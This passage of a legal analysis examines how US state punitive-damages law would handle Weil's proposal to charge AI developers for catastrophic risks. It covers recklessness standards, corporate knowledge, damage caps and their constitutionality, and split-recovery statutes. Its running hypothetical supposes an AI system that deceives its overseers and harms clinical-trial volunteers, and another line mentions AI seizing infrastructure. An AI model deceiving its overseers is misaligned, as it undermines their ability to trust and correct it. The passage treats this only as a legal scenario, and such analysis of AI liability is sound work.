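Suppose a company's safety team wrote in a memo that a planned release had a 0.2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and executives approved the release anyway. The memo would make it easy to prove that the company knew of the risk, even under Colorado's standard of proof. The plaintiffs would still have to show that approving the release amounted to conscious disregard.

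Internal documents were central to the *Fontaine* case. They showed that Philip Morris's scientists were finding carcinogens in smoke while its representatives denied there was any proof, and that the company compared its customers to "a hungry rat in a cage." Philip Morris was hiding a danger it knew was killing large numbers of people, so its documents were much stronger evidence of indifference than a memo in which an AI developer records a 0.2% risk and explains its efforts to reduce it.

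Whether such a memo could ever be enough depends on how the state defines the misconduct:

- Minnesota and Montana, in Shearer's survey, require knowledge or disregard of facts that create a high probability of injury. A 0.2% risk would fail, and so would a one-in-ten chance of the smaller harm.
- Florida's definition of gross negligence is conduct so reckless that it shows conscious disregard for the safety of the people exposed to it. It does not set a minimum probability.
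- Texas requires an extreme degree of risk, "considering the probability and magnitude of the potential harm," and actual awareness of it. This wording seems to let a huge potential loss make up for a low probability. But the Texas Supreme Court has also said that a remote possibility of injury is not an extreme risk.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a newer summary of the common law than the one quoted earlier, has a more useful definition of recklessness. A person is reckless if she knows of a risk and refuses a precaution whose burden is so slight relative to the risk that the refusal shows indifference. In Weil's example, a precaution that halved the $2 billion expected cost of a catastrophe would be worth $1 billion. A developer that knew this and skipped a $1 million test would look reckless. A developer that took every available precaution, and released the system because it thought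 the benefits justified the remaining risk, probably would not look reckless.

A developer's documented knowledge of a risk can amount to conscious disregard, but usually only when the plaintiffs can also identify an inexpensive precaution that the developer declined to take. In many of the cases that worry Weil, plaintiffs could not identify one.

The plaintiffs must also connect the developer's state of mind to their own injuries. In *Fontaine*, the judge told jurors that they could punish only conduct that caused Barbara Fontaine's illness and death. A memo about AI systems seizing control of infrastructure would not obviously show disregard for volunteers in a drug trial. A memo warning that the system deceives its overseers would help the plaintiffs far more, because deception could cause both a seizure of infrastructure and injuries to volunteers.

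### Proving that the risk was 0.2%

If the plaintiffs prove recklessness, the same 0.2% is used again in Weil's formula. In Florida, they would then have to prove that figure only by the ordinary civil standard, because it affects the amount of punitive damages.

Even under a higher standard of proof, plaintiffs would not have to show that the catastrophe was likely. They would have to prove only what estimate of its probability was reasonable at deployment, and a company memo giving the figure might be enough. Jurors can be sure beyond a reasonable doubt that a drum held 500 balls and that exactly one was red, even though the chance of drawing the red ball was only 1 in 500.

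Without a memo, the experts will disagree, and an ordinary standard of proof works poorly when they do. Suppose ten equally credible experts testify. Nine put the risk at 0.01% and one puts it at 2%. The average is 0.209%, which for a $1 trillion catastrophe gives an expected harm of about $2.1 billion. But only one of the ten thinks the risk was as high as 0.2%, so a jury asked whether it was more likely than not that high would say no. The jury would probably settle on 0.01%, which gives an expected harm of $100 million.

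Weil's formula is based on expected harm, so a statute adopting it should instruct jurors to average the plausible estimates rather than choose the one they find most convincing.

In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a 2024 summary of the proposal, Weil concedes that there is no precedent for calculating punitive damages from risks that never materialized. The *Fontaine* jury instructions came somewhat close by letting jurors consider how much harm might follow if similar conduct went undeterred. But the judge also told them not to punish Philip Morris for harm to anyone else, and nearly all the harm in Weil's calculation would fall on people who are not plaintiffs.

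### Whose knowledge counts

A company knows things only through its people, so states have rules about when it owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct. Under Florida's general statute, a company can owe them if it knowingly took part in the conduct, if its officers, directors or managers approved it, or if the company's own gross negligence contributed to the injury. An older version of Florida's nursing-home statute, published by the Florida Senate, included the same three grounds. Legislators later narrowed the nursing-home rule, and the Florida Senate's amended text requires that an officer, director or manager approved the specific conduct.

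Because no employee in Weil's example knew about the deception, the plaintiffs' best argument would probably be that the company itself was grossly negligent in releasing the system. The narrower nursing-home rule would not allow that argument.

California requires the malice, fraud or oppression to involve an officer, director or managing agent. This may be easier to show against an AI developer than in a typical case about a rogue employee, because senior people usually approve a major release. Their involvement would be much harder to show if a researcher's warning never reached them. The insurer in *Perlmutter* argued that its managers had not known what its lawyer was doing, and the appeals court agreed that the evidence against the company fell short. Muñiz took no position on that part of the case.

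These rules reward executives for staying uninformed, a version of the problem Ramakrishnan raises about safety research. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability rules can adequately fix it, and wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to check that developers investigate their risks properly.

### Following the rules

A developer might also show in its defense that it complied with every applicable regulation. At common law, such evidence helps but is seldom a complete defense, because a company can obey every rule and still ignore a danger the rules do not cover.

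Tennessee bars punitive damages against a defendant that substantially complied with federal and state regulations, if those regulations set specific standards for the activity and are meant to protect people like the plaintiff. Ohio gives manufacturers a similar defense when a government safety standard covers the alleged defect. According to Shearer, Colorado bars punitive damages in malpractice suits for accepted uses of approved drugs and for some nonstandard uses with written consent. Colorado's rule would not cover the experimental drug in Weil's example.

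Many leading AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests they will run and the results that would make them delay a release. A developer writes its own framework, so following it is not the same as meeting a government standard. Tennessee's defense might not apply even if a law required developers to publish and follow a framework, because each developer would still choose the specific standards.

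The framework would matter more as evidence of the developer's state of mind. Jurors would hesitate to find conscious disregard in a company that ran every test it had promised and delayed the release when one failed. A company that skipped a promised test would struggle to defend itself, since it had already identified the precaution as worth taking. A framework that permits release with a 0.2% risk of catastrophe is a hard case, because following it would show that the company was careful about procedure but also that it knew of the risk and accepted it.

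Compliance is a poor defense for a company that misleads people. Federal law dictated the warnings on Philip Morris's cigarette packages, and the *Fontaine* judge told jurors that the company did not have to provide stronger ones. The company still lost, partly because the family's claims included fraud, and the federal labeling law does not excuse deception. Mealey's (2026) reports that Philip Morris has asked the US Supreme Court to overturn the judgment, arguing that federal law displaces the claims. If the Massachusetts court's reasoning stands, an AI developer could not use its published framework to excuse reassuring statements that its own test results contradicted.

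## Do state constitutions forbid the caps?

A plaintiff who loses most of her punitive award to a cap can argue that the cap is unconstitutional. The federal right to a civil jury does not bind state courts, so she usually has to rely on her state's constitution. The highest courts of North Carolina, Ohio, Indiana and Georgia have upheld punitive caps, while Arkansas's struck one down and Missouri's refused to apply one to a fraud claim. A federal court held Tennessee's cap unconstitutional, but that ruling now looks doubtful.

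Even if such a challenge succeeded, the plaintiffs in Weil's clinical-trial example would be roughly where they would already be in California, which has no cap. There they would still have to prove malice, fraud or oppression, and defend a ratio of 200 to one under the federal Constitution.

### The arguments that usually fail

Georgia's leading case began when an employee of a behavioral health facility run by the Devereux Foundation sexually assaulted a 15-year-old resident, Tia McGee. A jury put her losses at $10 million, held the foundation responsible for half, and awarded $50 million in punitive damages against it. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $250,000, Georgia's limit for most torts. The state's supreme court upheld the cut in *Taylor v. The Devereux Foundation, Inc*, in an opinion by Justice Warren (2023).

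McGee's side argued that the cap violated the separation of powers, because reducing excessive verdicts is a judge's job. Yee and Riley (2023) explain in *Supreme Court of Georgia affirms decision that cap on punitive damages is constitutional* that the court saw no conflict, because a judge who reduces a verdict weighs the evidence in that case, whereas a cap applies automatically. An equal protection argument also failed, because the legislature needed only a rational reason for treating some plaintiffs differently from others. A cap can easily pass that test, since legislators can nearly always say they wanted to protect businesses from unpredictable verdicts.

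Many state constitutions also guarantee a remedy to anyone who suffers an injury. That guarantee is a better argument against a cap on compensation than against a punitive cap, which does not reduce compensation. Each clinical-trial participant would still collect the full $100,000 she lost.

### Constitutions that ban limits on damages

Arkansas's constitution lets the legislature set compensation for workplace injuries but otherwise forbids laws limiting the amount people can recover for injuries to themselves or their property.

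Rice farmers relied on this provision in *Bayer CropScience v. Schafer* (2011). An experimental, genetically engineered rice had entered the commercial supply, and the price of American rice fell. The jury awarded the farmers about $6 million in compensation and $42 million in punitive damages. The Arkansas Supreme Court treated punitive damages as part of the amount recovered for an injury, so it struck down the state's cap on them. Arkansas still had no cap in the 2024 survey of state limits described earlier.

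The case fairly closely resembles the AI accidents that worry Weil, since a company lost control of an experimental technology and other people bore the cost. But the punitive award was only about seven times the farmers' loss, and it punished Bayer for harm that had actually happened.

Arizona, Kentucky, Pennsylvania and Wyoming have similar bans. None of these states has a general cap on punitive damages, so the bans mainly protect against future caps.

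### Is the size of a punishment a fact?

Elsewhere, the most serious challenges rely on the right to a jury trial, which many state constitutions say must remain "inviolate." If that right includes having a jury decide how much the defendant owes, a law that takes away most of the jury's award seems to violate it.

One reply is that the right to a jury covers questions of fact, and the proper size of a punishment is not a question of fact. The US Supreme Court took this view of punitive damages in *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman Tool Group* (2001). Indiana's Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *State v. Doe* (2013). A jury had awarded $5,000 in compensation and $150,000 in punitive damages to a man who was sexually abused by a priest as a child. The court upheld a cap that reduced the punitive award to $50,000.

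This reasoning fits Weil's proposal less well than it fits ordinary punitive damages. In *Cooper Industries*, the Court said that compensation, unlike punitive damages, raises questions of "historical or predictive fact." A jury applying Weil's formula would have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and the harm it would cause, and those look like questions of predictive fact. Plaintiffs could argue that a legislature has less power to override such an estimate than to override a jury's sense of how much punishment a company deserves. No court has considered this argument, and a judge might answer that charging a defendant for harm that never happened is still a policy choice.

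North Carolina's Supreme Court upheld the state's cap in *Rhyne v. K-Mart Corp.* (2004), relying on the wording of the state constitution. The jury had awarded a couple $11.5 million each in punitive damages after a confrontation with store employees, and the trial judge cut each award to $250,000. The constitution guarantees a jury in disputes "respecting property," and the court held that plaintiffs have no property interest in punitive damages. This reasoning does not easily apply in states whose jury guarantees are not limited to property.

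In *Arbino v. Johnson & Johnson* (2007), Ohio's Supreme Court put more weight on the legislature's power to decide which remedies the law allows. Melisa Arbino alleged that a birth-control patch had injured her, and a federal judge asked the Ohio court about the caps before any jury had made an award. The court upheld the punitive cap, which is still in force. It reasoned that a state can limit punitive damages without interfering with the jury's role.

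### What would a jury have done in 1798?

Georgia's court gives the jury right more force, but only for the kinds of cases juries decided in 1798, when the right entered the state's constitution. If juries then heard the plaintiff's type of claim and set the kind of damages she wants, the legislature cannot cap those damages. Few Georgia court records survive from before 1798, so the judges mostly look at English cases.

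The first question was easy in McGee's case because she was suing over unsafe premises, and English courts had long held innkeepers responsible for failing to protect their guests' goods and horses.

The second issue was harder. Devereux argued that the large awards in old English cases only compensated people for humiliation and distress. Warren disagreed, because some of the judges had openly approved of punishment. In *Huckle v. Money* (1763), for example, the king's messengers held a printer for about six hours on an unlawful warrant. They gave him beefsteaks and beer, and he suffered very little, but the jury awarded him £300. The chief justice approved the award as a response to an abuse of power.

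But the defendants in the punishment cases McGee's lawyers cited had all acted intentionally. They had searched houses unlawfully, ordered a flogging, or, in one case, taken a man's turtle for a dinner party and hit him when he came to collect it. McGee's lawyers had accused Devereux only of an "entire want of care." That is enough for punitive damages under Georgia's modern statute, but the lawyers could not show that an eighteenth-century jury would have punished it.

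Warren acknowledged that the English cases did not expressly limit punishment to intentional wrongs. McGee's side lost because a challenger must show that a statute clearly conflicts with the constitution, and the historical record contained too little evidence to show that. In principle, a later plaintiff could reopen the question by finding an old enough English case in which a jury punished recklessness.

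Until someone does, the constitutional right adds little to the cap's own exemption for specific intent to harm. Most AI accidents would involve recklessness at worst, so neither the right nor the exemption would apply.

### Why caps on compensation are more vulnerable

The same test has had the opposite result for compensation. In *Atlanta Oculoplastic Surgery v. Nestlehutt* (2010), Georgia's Supreme Court struck down a $350,000 limit on noneconomic damages in a medical malpractice case. Eighteenth-century juries had decided malpractice claims and compensated patients for pain as well as expense, without having to find that the doctor had acted intentionally.

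The court reaffirmed that decision on June 16, 2026. April Clark had died after surgeons perforated her bowel during an operation to remove a cyst. A jury awarded $2.5 million for her pain and suffering and $29.25 million for the value of her life, and the trial judge cut the larger sum to $350,000. In *Clark v. Leigh*, Chief Justice Peterson (2026) set that reduction aside.

The doctors had asked the court to treat the jury right as a rule about who finds the facts, which is how Oregon's Supreme Court reads its own constitution. On that view, a jury must decide the amount of a patient's damages, but the legislature can decide how much of that amount the defendant must pay. Peterson replied that such a right would be "hollow and illusory."

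The court in *Peterson* did not decide whether the jury right protects damages for wrongful death. The malpractice statute applies one limit to the total of all noneconomic damages. Under *Nestlehutt*, the jury right protects damages for pain and suffering, so the court could not apply the limit to a total that included them. Rewriting the statute to cap only the other noneconomic damages was the legislature's job.

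Georgia's punitive cap also sets one maximum for the whole case. A plaintiff who won punitive damages for both intentional and reckless conduct might therefore argue that the constitutionally protected part of the award invalidates the cap for the entire award. *Taylor* does not settle this, because McGee's side did not claim that Devereux had acted intentionally.

Andrews (2026), a lawyer at the business-oriented Washington Legal Foundation, complains in *A Law Too Constitutional to Enforce, Too Doubtful to Defend* that only a constitutional amendment could now restore the malpractice limit. That seems right for pain and suffering, but the legislature might still be able to cap wrongful death damages separately.

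Andrews's argument about consistency is stronger. Georgia long ago replaced injured workers' right to sue their employers with a compensation system that does not use juries. If the legislature can abolish a jury claim, it is odd that it cannot limit the damages. Justice Charlie Bethel made much the same point in a concurrence to Peterson's opinion, but voted to keep the precedent because the history was too unclear to justify overruling it. Georgia's rule is therefore secure for now, though some of the judges applying it are not sure it is correct.

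### Tennessee's cap is in limbo

Tennessee limits most punitive awards to $500,000 or twice compensatory damages, whichever is greater. Tamarin Lindenberg challenged that limit in a lawsuit over an insurer's refusal to pay her former husband's $350,000 life insurance policy. A jury awarded her $3 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $700,000.

In *Lindenberg v. Jackson National Life Insurance Co.* (2018), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, had to predict how the state's supreme court would rule on the cap. Two of the three judges concluded that the cap violated the state constitution's right to a jury trial. They found that juries were awarding punitive damages around 1796, when Tennessee adopted its first constitution. They also cited an 1839 assault case in which the state's supreme court called the amount of damages a question "purely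 of fact."

The majority in the Tennessee case treated the cap as invalid in general, which made the challenge much easier to win. Georgia's court instead asked whether eighteenth-century juries would have punished the particular kind of misconduct.

Tennessee's Supreme Court undermined this prediction in February 2020. In *McClay v. Airport Management Services, LLC*, the court upheld the state's cap on noneconomic damages against a jury-trial challenge, in an opinion by Chief Justice Bivins and over two dissents. It called the reasoning in *Lindenberg* "unpersuasive" but gave no opinion on the punitive cap. Butler Snow's *Reflections on McClay Part II* (2020) concludes that *Lindenberg* is "largely undone." Butler Snow represented the insurer in *Lindenberg*, so it is hardly neutral, but its reading is reasonable, because it would be surprising if Tennessee's jury right protected punitive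 damages but not compensation.

Tennessee's state courts do not have to follow *Lindenberg*, and federal judges might not follow it either. In *Lindenberg*, the Sixth Circuit abandoned one of its own earlier rulings because later Tennessee decisions supported the opposite view. A future panel could cite *McClay* as a reason to abandon *Lindenberg*. The cap would probably apply in a suit against an AI developer in Tennessee.

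### Why a new AI claim may be easier to cap

In Missouri, the same cap can be valid for one claim and invalid for another, even when both arise from the same conduct. Lillian Lewellen, a 77-year-old widow, went to a Kansas City car dealership that advertised cars for $49 a month. Staff assured her she would pay only that much but signed her up for a loan costing $387.45 a month. The dealership covered the difference at first but soon stopped, and the lender repossessed the car.

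Lewellen sued for common-law fraud and for breach of the Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, a consumer protection statute. The jury found that she had lost $25,000 and awarded $1 million in punitive damages on each claim. She took judgment against the dealership's owner, Chad Franklin, for fraud and against the dealership for the statutory violation. Missouri limits punitive damages to the greater of $500,000 or five times the judgment, so the trial judge reduced the award against Franklin to $500,000 and the award against the dealership to $539,050.

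In *Lewellen v. Franklin* (2014), the Supreme Court of Missouri restored the full $1 million award on the fraud claim. The court held that the legislature could not limit the award because juries decided fraud cases and set punitive damages in 1820, when Missouri adopted its constitution. Lewellen did not challenge the cut to the statutory award, presumably because the court had upheld the cap for claims under that act two years earlier. The act did not exist in 1820, and a legislature that creates a claim can also limit the damages for it.

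The Missouri judges were unanimous, but as a Federalist Society commentary points out, they were following a 2012 malpractice decision that had split the court four to three. The legislature got around that earlier decision in 2015 by replacing the common-law malpractice claim with a statutory one and capping the noneconomic damages. The same court upheld the new cap in *Ordinola v. University Physician Associates* (2021).

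If Missouri created a new claim against AI developers without mentioning punitive damages limits, the general cap would probably apply, and plaintiffs could not use *Lewellen* to remove it. If the clinical-trial participants sued under the new statute, they could collect at most $50 million of their $2 billion. An ordinary negligence claim would at least give them an argument that the cap was invalid. The legislature could later replace the negligence claim with a capped statutory one, as Missouri did with malpractice.

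The legislature's control over new claims also helps Weil. A law that requires juries to use a damages formula limits their discretion, and a developer might argue that this violates its own right to a jury. That argument would be weaker against a claim that did not exist in 1820. A legislature that created a new claim would therefore have more freedom to set very large damages, although later legislatures would be equally free to reduce them.

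Strict liability is harder to classify. Courts usually trace the modern rule for abnormally dangerous activities to *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s, which is too late for the historical tests in Georgia and Missouri, but Georgia's court accepts a reasonable historical equivalent. Warren cites a 1794 English case about the owner of a "mischievous animal," which may be the closest eighteenth-century parallel to a misaligned AI system. Even if a court accepted the comparison, the plaintiffs would still have to show that juries at the time punished owners as well as making them pay compensation.

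### Could courts clear the way on their own?

If a court in a state with a historical test adopted Weil's suggestion and allowed punitive damages without malice or recklessness, the state's cap would be harder to strike down. Plaintiffs would first have to persuade the judges to abandon an old limit on punitive damages, then argue that juries were already making this kind of award two centuries ago. Georgia's court would not accept that second argument even for awards based on recklessness.

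Plaintiffs who could prove recklessness or fraud under existing law would have a better chance, at least in Missouri. The Supreme Court of Missouri also rejected Franklin's argument that the award violated federal due process, although $1 million was 40 times Lewellen's loss. The clinical-trial award would require a ratio five times as high, and it would be based on danger to people who were not in court.

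A legislature that wants damages scaled to a catastrophe can exempt AI claims from its own cap, whether or not any of these challenges succeeds. The constitutional rulings matter more for whether the exemption would last. In most states, a later legislature could restore the cap after an expensive verdict or a change in party control. In Arkansas, it would probably have to amend the constitution or repeal the claim altogether.

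## What happens when the state takes part of the award?

A legislature that lifted its cap for AI claims would still have to decide who gets the money. Eight states have split-recovery statutes, which give the government part of some or all punitive awards. In Georgia product liability cases, the government takes 75%. The developer owes the same amount after a verdict no matter who receives it, but the plaintiffs have less to gain from a trial, so they will accept less to settle.

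The usual reason for these laws is that punitive damages can give a plaintiff far more than she lost. Sharkey (2004), in *Governor Schwarzenegger Pumps Up Tort Reform*, imagines someone who loses $10,000 and collects $10 million in punitive damages. If the award is meant to punish the company and deter others, it is not obvious why she should get all of it. The same question arises for the participants in Weil's clinical trial, whose punitive damages would be 200 times their loss.

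### The rules in eight states

Twelve states enacted split-recovery statutes between 1985 and 2000, by the count of Dodson (2000), in *Assessing the Practicality and Constitutionality of Alaska's Split-Recovery Punitive Damages Statute*. Kansas repealed its law in 1988, Colorado in 1995 and Florida in 1997, and New York's 1992 law included its own expiry date. The other eight states still have theirs:

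| State | State's share | Lawyers' fees | Where the money goes | Claims covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 50% | In injury and property cases, based on the whole award | General fund | All |
| Georgia | 75% | State bears a proportionate part | State treasury | Product liability only |
| Illinois | Up to the judge | Judge sets a reasonable fee, no higher than the contract allows | Department of Human Services | All, if the judge chooses |
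| Indiana | 75% | Paid from the plaintiff's 25% | Violent crime victims' fund | Nearly all |
| Iowa | Whatever remains after fees and up to 25% for the plaintiff | Come off first | Civil reparations trust fund | Conduct not aimed at the plaintiff, except patient care and commercial vehicle cases |
| Missouri | 50% | Come off first | Tort victims' compensation fund | All except health care claims |
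| Oregon | 70% | Paid from the plaintiff's 30%, up to 20% of the punitive award | 60% to crime victims, 10% to court facilities | All |
| Utah | 50% of the amount above $50,000 | State and plaintiff each bear a proportionate part | Victims' services fund | All |

How a state treats the lawyer's fee can matter as much as the percentage the state takes. Suppose a lawyer will receive 40% of whatever the plaintiff wins, and the jury awards $1 million in punitive damages for an injury. Alaska Statutes' *Punitive damages* (2023) sends half to the state, and another section of the statutes bases the lawyer's fee on the full award. The state gets $500,000, the lawyer $400,000 and the plaintiff $100,000. Missouri deducts the fee first, so the state and the plaintiff would probably get $300,000 each. A 2026 bill, the Missouri Senate's *Senate Bill No. 980*, would restrict who can claim from the state's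 fund but not change this division.

Oregon limits the lawyer's fee to 20% of the punitive award, according to FindLaw, so the plaintiff keeps at least 10%. Utah Code's *Punitive Damages*, by contrast, requires the state to pay its part of the cost of winning the award. Since May 2025, Utah's share has gone to victims' services instead of the general fund.

Illinois gives plaintiffs the least certainty about their share. Illinois Statutes' *Punitive damages* (2025) lets the trial judge divide the award among the plaintiff, her lawyer and the state, with no fixed percentages. In the Illinois Appellate Court's *Marston v. Walgreen Company* (2009), a pharmacist who had been stealing and using the store's drugs for years gave Leonard Kulisek a diabetes drug instead of his gout medicine. Kulisek's kidneys failed, and he died 22 months later. A jury awarded $25 million in punitive damages, and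 the trial judge gave about $16.7 million to the state, $8.3 million to the lawyers and $100 to Kulisek's estate. The appeals court threw out the whole award because Illinois did not generally allow punitive damages after the injured person's death.

### Is the award the plaintiff's property?

The federal Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Plaintiffs have often argued that split-recovery statutes violate this rule. They usually lose, because courts hold that nobody has a right to punitive damages. A legislature that could abolish punitive damages can instead grant a plaintiff only a quarter of the award, and on this view she never owns the rest.

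In Indiana, Doris Cheatham argued that the state's share of her punitive award was a taking. Casebriefs' *Cheatham v. Pohle* recounts that after the couple divorced, Michael Pohle distributed at least 60 copies of intimate photographs of her, adding her name, workplace and phone number. A jury awarded her $100,000 in compensation and $100,000 in punitive damages, but the statute left her only $25,000 of the punitive award. In *Cheatham v. Pohle* (2003), the Indiana Supreme Court found no taking. It also held that the statute did not unconstitutionally demand the services of her lawyer, who had in effect won $75,000 for the state.

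The trial court in *Cheatham v. Pohle* had entered judgment for Cheatham for the full $200,000. A dissenting judge argued that the judgment was therefore already her property and that the state was confiscating part of it.

The Colorado Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument twelve years earlier. DeWayne Kirk won $118,980 in exemplary damages from the publisher of the *Rocky Mountain News*, and a 1986 law required him to pay a third of whatever he collected into the state's general fund. In *Kirk v. The Denver Publishing Company* (1991), the court called the payment a "forced taking of the judgment creditor's property." According to the American Tort Reform Association's *Punitive Damages Reform*, the payment violated both the state and federal constitutions.

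The wording of the statutes explains some of the disagreement. Colorado let the plaintiff collect the whole award before claiming a share, so the money looked like the plaintiff's property. Under the current Indiana Code, the state's interest takes effect when the jury announces its verdict, so the plaintiff never owns the whole award. Utah's old law applied to punitive damages "awarded and paid," but in 2004 the Utah Legislature rewrote it so that the judgment sets aside the state's half.

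Oregon's Supreme Court rejected a wider set of challenges in *DeMendoza v. Huffman* (2002). When the plaintiffs sued, the law left them 40% of a punitive award. They argued that the statute violated their right to a jury and their property rights. The jury argument has sometimes defeated caps, but it is weaker against a split. According to Prison Legal News' *Oregon Seizure of Punitive Damages for Victim Fund Upheld*, the court reasoned that the statute only distributes the award, so no judge has to re-examine the jury's decision. Five years later, in *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Oregon's share was neither a taking nor an excessive fine under the federal Constitution. Both rulings appear in the case notes to Oregon Revised Statutes' *Distribution of punitive damages*.

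Missouri's Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2002, according to Missouri Revised Statutes' *Tort victims' compensation fund established* (2019). In *Evans v. State*, people who expected to bring injury suits challenged a package of Alaska tort reforms that included the state's half share, and the court upheld the package on its face. In a later Alaska case, *Reust v. Alaska Petroleum Contractors Inc*, the jury awarded $4.3 million in punitive damages to a man whom the company had unlawfully dismissed. The trial judge rejected his constitutional objections, cut the award to $500,000 under a cap for employment cases, and gave half of that to the state. Reust was left with less than 6% of the jury's award, before paying his lawyers.

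A statute that created a new claim against AI developers would be even safer from a takings challenge, because it could give plaintiffs a right to only part of the award from the beginning.

### Settling without the state

The more serious problem is that the plaintiff and defendant can settle and leave the state with nothing. The economists Daughety and Reinganum (2000) modeled this bargaining in *Found Money?* and found that split-recovery statutes make settlements smaller and trials less likely.

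As a simplified example, suppose a plaintiff and an AI developer both believe there is a 50% chance that a jury will award $100 million in punitive damages, and a trial would cost each side $2 million. If the plaintiff can keep the whole award, she expects to gain $48 million from a trial and the developer expects to lose $52 million, so they should settle for about $50 million.

If the state takes half of any award, a trial is worth only $23 million to the plaintiff but would still cost the developer $52 million. If they settle at the midpoint, $37.5 million, each side does $14.5 million better than it would expect to at trial, and the state gets nothing.

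The state's share can also lead to settlements that would not otherwise happen. Suppose the plaintiff thinks her chance of winning is 60%, while the developer thinks it is 40%. Without a split, she wants at least $58 million and the developer will pay no more than $42 million, so they go to trial. With the split, she will accept as little as $28 million, so they can settle.

The developer's payment matters most for Weil's purposes, and it fell from $50 million to $37.5 million in the first version of the example. A developer that can count on settling with plaintiffs who would keep only part of a verdict will pay too little for the risk it took.

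How easily the parties can avoid giving the state a share of the award depends on when the state's right to it takes effect. In Missouri, they can settle until no court can review the award. In a doctor's suit against a clinic, the Missouri Supreme Court declined to hear the clinic's appeal in May 2018, and the state filed notice of its lien. The doctor and the clinic settled in June. In 2019, the Missouri Court of Appeals held that the settlement defeated the lien, presumably because the clinic could still have asked the US Supreme Court for review.

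Oregon's Department of Justice becomes a creditor when the verdict is entered, but the state's supreme court held in *Patton v. Target Corporation* (2010) that the parties may settle between verdict and judgment without the department's consent. Indiana's rule prevents this by protecting the state's interest from the moment of the verdict. No state's rule applies to settlements made before trial, when a developer facing a $2 billion claim would gain the most from settling.

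A legislature could try to take a share of settlements too. The parties would then have a reason to describe the whole payment as compensation, and a judge would have to work out how much of it really was. Sanders, in *Uncle Sam and the Partitioning Punitive Problem*, also concludes that settlements make split-recovery statutes too easy to avoid, and proposes expanding the federal tax on punitive damages instead. It seems parties could avoid that tax in the same way if compensation is taxed at a lower rate.

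States do sometimes collect their share. In 2012, Philip Morris paid Oregon more than $102 million from a punitive award won by a smoker's estate, according to the law firm Smith Freed. The state gave $46 million of this to the estate under an earlier settlement between them.

### The state's conflicting interests

A state that owns part of a punitive award may not want to collect it. In Oregon, the German truck manufacturer Man AG won $850 million from its competitor Freightliner, including $350 million in punitive damages. The state was entitled to 60% of the punitive award. The companies then settled, Man AG gave up the punitive damages, and the trial court vacated the judgment. Oregon intervened to claim its money, and an appeals court agreed that it had the right to do so.

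But Freightliner also had a factory in Portland. City and county officials warned that the state's claim might drive the company away, and in October 2008 Freightliner announced it would close the plant. A state spokesman denied any connection. The following spring, according to Horvitz & Levy's *Oregon Drops Punitive Damages Claim in Order to Save Jobs* (2009), Oregon gave up its $200 million claim in exchange for a $150,000 donation to a crime victims' fund, plus another $300,000 if the plant closed anyway.

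This may have been a good deal for the people of Portland, but it barely punished Freightliner. Even if the company had to make both payments, it would have paid less than 0.25% of the state's claim. An AI developer with a large office or data center in the state could bargain the same way, and Indiana's attorney general has express authority to accept less than the state's 75% share. A statute meant to deter catastrophes would need to limit that authority, perhaps by requiring a judge to approve any reduction.

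States can also come to depend on the money. In 2011, Oregon reduced the plaintiff's share from 40% to 30% through *House Bill 3525*, an act about courthouse improvements. In California, Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger proposed in 2004 that the state take 75% of all punitive awards. He estimated this would cut the budget deficit by $450 million, while the state's independent analysts estimated $60 million. Plaintiffs' lawyers and corporate lawyers both attacked the plan.

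A government that profits from large awards has a reason to make them easy to win. *The Constitutionality of Split-Recovery Punitive Damage Statutes* (Rabe 2008) argues that defendants should therefore get protections like those in a criminal trial. A related question is when a state's share turns an award into a fine.

### Money for harm to other people

The case for sharing is strongest for the kind of award Weil has in mind, in which most of the money has little to do with the plaintiffs. Sharkey (2003), in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages*, argues that large punitive awards often crudely compensate for harm to people who are not in court. She proposes making this explicit by having juries award individual damages to the plaintiffs and "societal" damages for the defendant's other victims, who could later claim their losses from a fund. Where the harm was too diffuse for that, the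 money could go to a program that dealt with the same type of harm.

Sharkey treats Iowa's statute as a model. Under the Iowa Code, the jury decides whether the defendant aimed its conduct specifically at the plaintiff. If so, the plaintiff keeps the whole award. Otherwise, the plaintiff gets at most 25% after costs and fees, and the rest goes to a trust fund for legal help for poor people or for insurance assistance. The American Tort Reform Association notes that Iowa's Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 1991.

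Iowa's test fits most AI accidents well, since releasing an unsafe system endangers the public. The clinical trial is less clear, because the AI system deceived particular people, but the company's own misconduct was deploying the system, which was not aimed at anyone. A jury that focused on the deployment would send most of the punitive award to the fund. If an AI system crashed a commercial truck, the plaintiff would keep the whole award, because in 2023 Iowa exempted cases about the operation of commercial vehicles.

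Sharkey's theory covers only part of Weil's proposal, though. She wants to compensate "real and identifiable societal losses," but in a near miss the wider public has not yet lost anything. Even if exposure to the risk counts as a loss, $2 billion divided among everyone in the United States is about $6 each, which would hardly be worth the cost of distributing it.

Weil has instead suggested an AI safety fund. This is appealing because a penalty for creating a risk would help reduce that risk. The choice of recipient does not affect deterrence, since the developer loses $2 billion whether the money goes to trial participants, crime victims or safety researchers. The fund would therefore have to be justified by its results. If it mainly paid for research that developers would otherwise have funded themselves, it would return some of the penalty to them.

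Missouri's fund compensates people who cannot collect from whoever injured them. A similar fund for AI could save its money for the victims of an actual catastrophe. Suppose 500 deployments each carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, and each led to a $2 billion payment. The fund would take in $1 trillion, and on average there would be one catastrophe to pay for. The payments would work like insurance premiums, much like the indemnity fees Trout proposes. The fund would fail if the catastrophe came before it had collected enough money, or if most dangerous deployments never produced a near miss.

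The jury probably should not be told about the fund that receives the state's share, whichever fund that is. An Oregon appeals court disapproved of an instruction that told jurors how the state would divide the award, because the division had no proper bearing on whether to punish the defendant or how much. Jurors who knew that their verdict would pay for AI safety might raise their estimate of the risk.

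### Dividing $2 billion in Georgia

Georgia juries have made product-liability awards on this scale. In 2022 one awarded $1.7 billion in punitive damages, according to the Institute for Legal Reform (2025), which is part of the US Chamber of Commerce. The case was still on appeal in early 2025.

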